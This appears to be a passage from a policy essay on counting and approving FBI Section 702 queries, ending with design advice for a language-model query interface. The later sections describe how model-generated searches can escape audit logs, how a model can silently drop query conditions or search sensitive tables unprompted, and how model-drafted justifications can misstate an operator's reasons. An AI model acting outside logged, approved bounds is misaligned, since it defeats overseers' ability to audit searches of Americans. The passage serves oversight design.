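The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) shares this concern and warns that too few searches could lead the FBI to miss threats. The board never voted on this staff report. According to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), the board normally has five members and needs three to conduct oversight business.

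The evidence for audit fatigue is thin. None of the staff the inspector general's office interviewed admitted to avoiding searches, and neither the FBI nor its overseers had analysed why searches fell. The number of searches also rose by about a third in 2025 while the checks remained in place. But it had fallen by 90% the year before, when the law began to require approval for every search about an American, and some of those lost searches may have been useful. Just Security argues that a warrant requirement would solve the problem, because a judge would refuse weak requests in advance and agents would have less reason to fear punishment.

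### The secret ruling and the lapsed law

The system now records and restricts each use of the repaired filter as if it were several separate queries, according to the board staff's account summarised in the Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA*. This rule is stricter than treating the filter as part of the original search, and it makes new counts hard to compare with old ones.

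In March 2026 the surveillance court issued another opinion, which remains secret. Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from an advocacy group that favours warrants, relays reports in the New York Times and the Washington Post that the FBI had been using a second, similar filter without following the rules of the 2024 law, and that the NSA and CIA had similar tools. If so, the 2025 figures for all three agencies are incomplete. This evidence about the opinion is second-hand, so the details may turn out differently.

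Macon (2026), in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*, dates the ruling to 17 March. He also says the ruling found that the FBI violated the Constitution, but he seems to have confused it with an older one. The date fits the deadline of 13 September that he reports the government missed, which is 180 days later. *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy* (2026), a government summary of the 2024 law, says that officials must review significant rulings for public release within 180 days. The ruling was still secret on 29 October, when Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law by withholding it.

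Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect (2026) that Congress should redefine "query" to prevent "creative interpretations by the FBI". Congress has not settled the matter. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the House voted on 29 April to extend Section 702 to 2029, with monthly outside reviews of every FBI search for an American's information. On 5 June the Senate declined, 47–52, to take up the bill.

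Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the court approved a one-year certification in March, and that the law lets collection run until that certification expires. The Brennan Center calculates that it expires on 17 March 2027. In early December, it was still unclear whether Congress would renew the law through the annual defence bill, or whether a renewal would require warrants for searches about Americans.

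In a letter of 12 November, more than two dozen groups opposed using the defence bill. They argued that reform was more urgent because AI tools make it cheaper and easier to compile and analyse Americans' data, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

### Fixing the unit for a language interface

The FBI's filter let a user start a new search by choosing a name from a list. With a language interface, a single sentence can start dozens. Suppose an investigator types: "Who did this number call in March, and what did the Americans among them say about the shipment?" The system finds 30 people, looks up the nationality of each, retrieves the messages of the four Americans and picks out those about the shipment. Along the way, it runs some probes and rejected candidates. An agency could count this request in several ways:

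| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Sentences typed | 1 |
| SQL statements executed | 9 |
| People looked up | 30 |
| Americans whose messages the system retrieved | 4 |

Each count is accurate, so an agency that chooses its unit afterwards can choose the one that looks best. The unit also determines what an approver sees. Nobody knows who the four Americans are when the investigator types the sentence, so a lawyer who approves the sentence can't judge whether there are enough facts to justify searching for each of them. If the law requires that judgement, the software has to stop after the nationality check, show the four names and wait for approval.

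Counting SQL statements won't solve the problem, because one statement can search for 19,000 people. It would also miss some searches. Suppose the system has already put 200 messages into the model's prompt and the operator asks, "Which of these are from Smith?" This search does the same job as the FBI's filter, but the model can answer without running any SQL, so the database log wouldn't record it.

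A workable rule would be to count as a query every use of a term to single out a protected person's records, whether the term appears in the operator's sentence, the generated SQL, a filter on the screen or a follow-up that the model answers from its prompt. The agency needs to write this rule before it builds the interface, because the software can log only the events its developers programmed it to recognise.

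Logging and approval don't need the same unit. Software can log every statement and follow-up without any effort from the operator, but each approval takes somebody's time. A staff that asks 300 questions a day, with 24 candidate queries for each, would execute 7,200 queries daily, nearly as many as the 7,413 US-person queries the FBI reported for all of 2025. If every candidate needed a lawyer's approval, the staff would stop using the interface. It is more sensible to log everything and require approval only for new people, more sensitive data or a new purpose.

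Approval before execution conflicts with some of the methods that make generated queries more accurate. A system that compares the results of 24 candidate queries has searched the data 24 times before it chooses one. If the law treats each run as a search, either the system has to test its candidates on invented data first, or the approver has to see all of them.

The approval should also apply to the exact query. In the FBI's systems, users obtain approval on a form and then type the approver's name and the date into the search system, so nothing automatically prevents them from running a different search. An interface could store the fingerprint of the approved query and refuse to run any other. This would have blocked the 12 searches that left out their approved limits. It would also block a query if a model dropped one of its conditions during an automatic repair.

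The 2021 change of default is relevant to how the model chooses tables. If the schema in its prompt includes tables of intercepted messages, the model may search them to answer an ordinary question, and the operator may never find out. The safer design leaves such tables out of the prompt until the operator opts in.

Written justifications lose much of their value if the operator doesn't write them. The FBI used to offer users a menu of ready-made reasons, and in 2021 the surveillance court doubted that choosing one amounted to a statement of facts. The FBI then required users to write their own justifications. More recently, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, developers of an FBI training tool were exploring machine learning to help users write these statements. If a model drafts the justification, the audit record may contain a persuasive reason that the operator never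 had. The software should at least store the operator's own words separately from the model's draft.

The log should include refused requests too. The inspector general's office recommended that the FBI keep all requests for its most sensitive searches, including those that the deputy director doesn't approve. The FBI replied that this would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy. The office disagreed, because overseers need the rejected requests to see whether the FBI applies its standards consistently. The case for logging refusals is stronger for a language interface, because an operator can reword a refused question until the system accepts it.

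Finally, someone has to look for searches that leave no record, because an auditor who reads only the log can't find them. The National Security Division's lawyers have no access to the FBI's main system, but they sometimes watch staff use it and have periodically found functions that break the rules. An agency can look more systematically by planting a test record, retrieving it through every button, filter and follow-up question the interface offers, and checking that each attempt appears in the log. It should repeat the test whenever it adds a feature or replaces the model.
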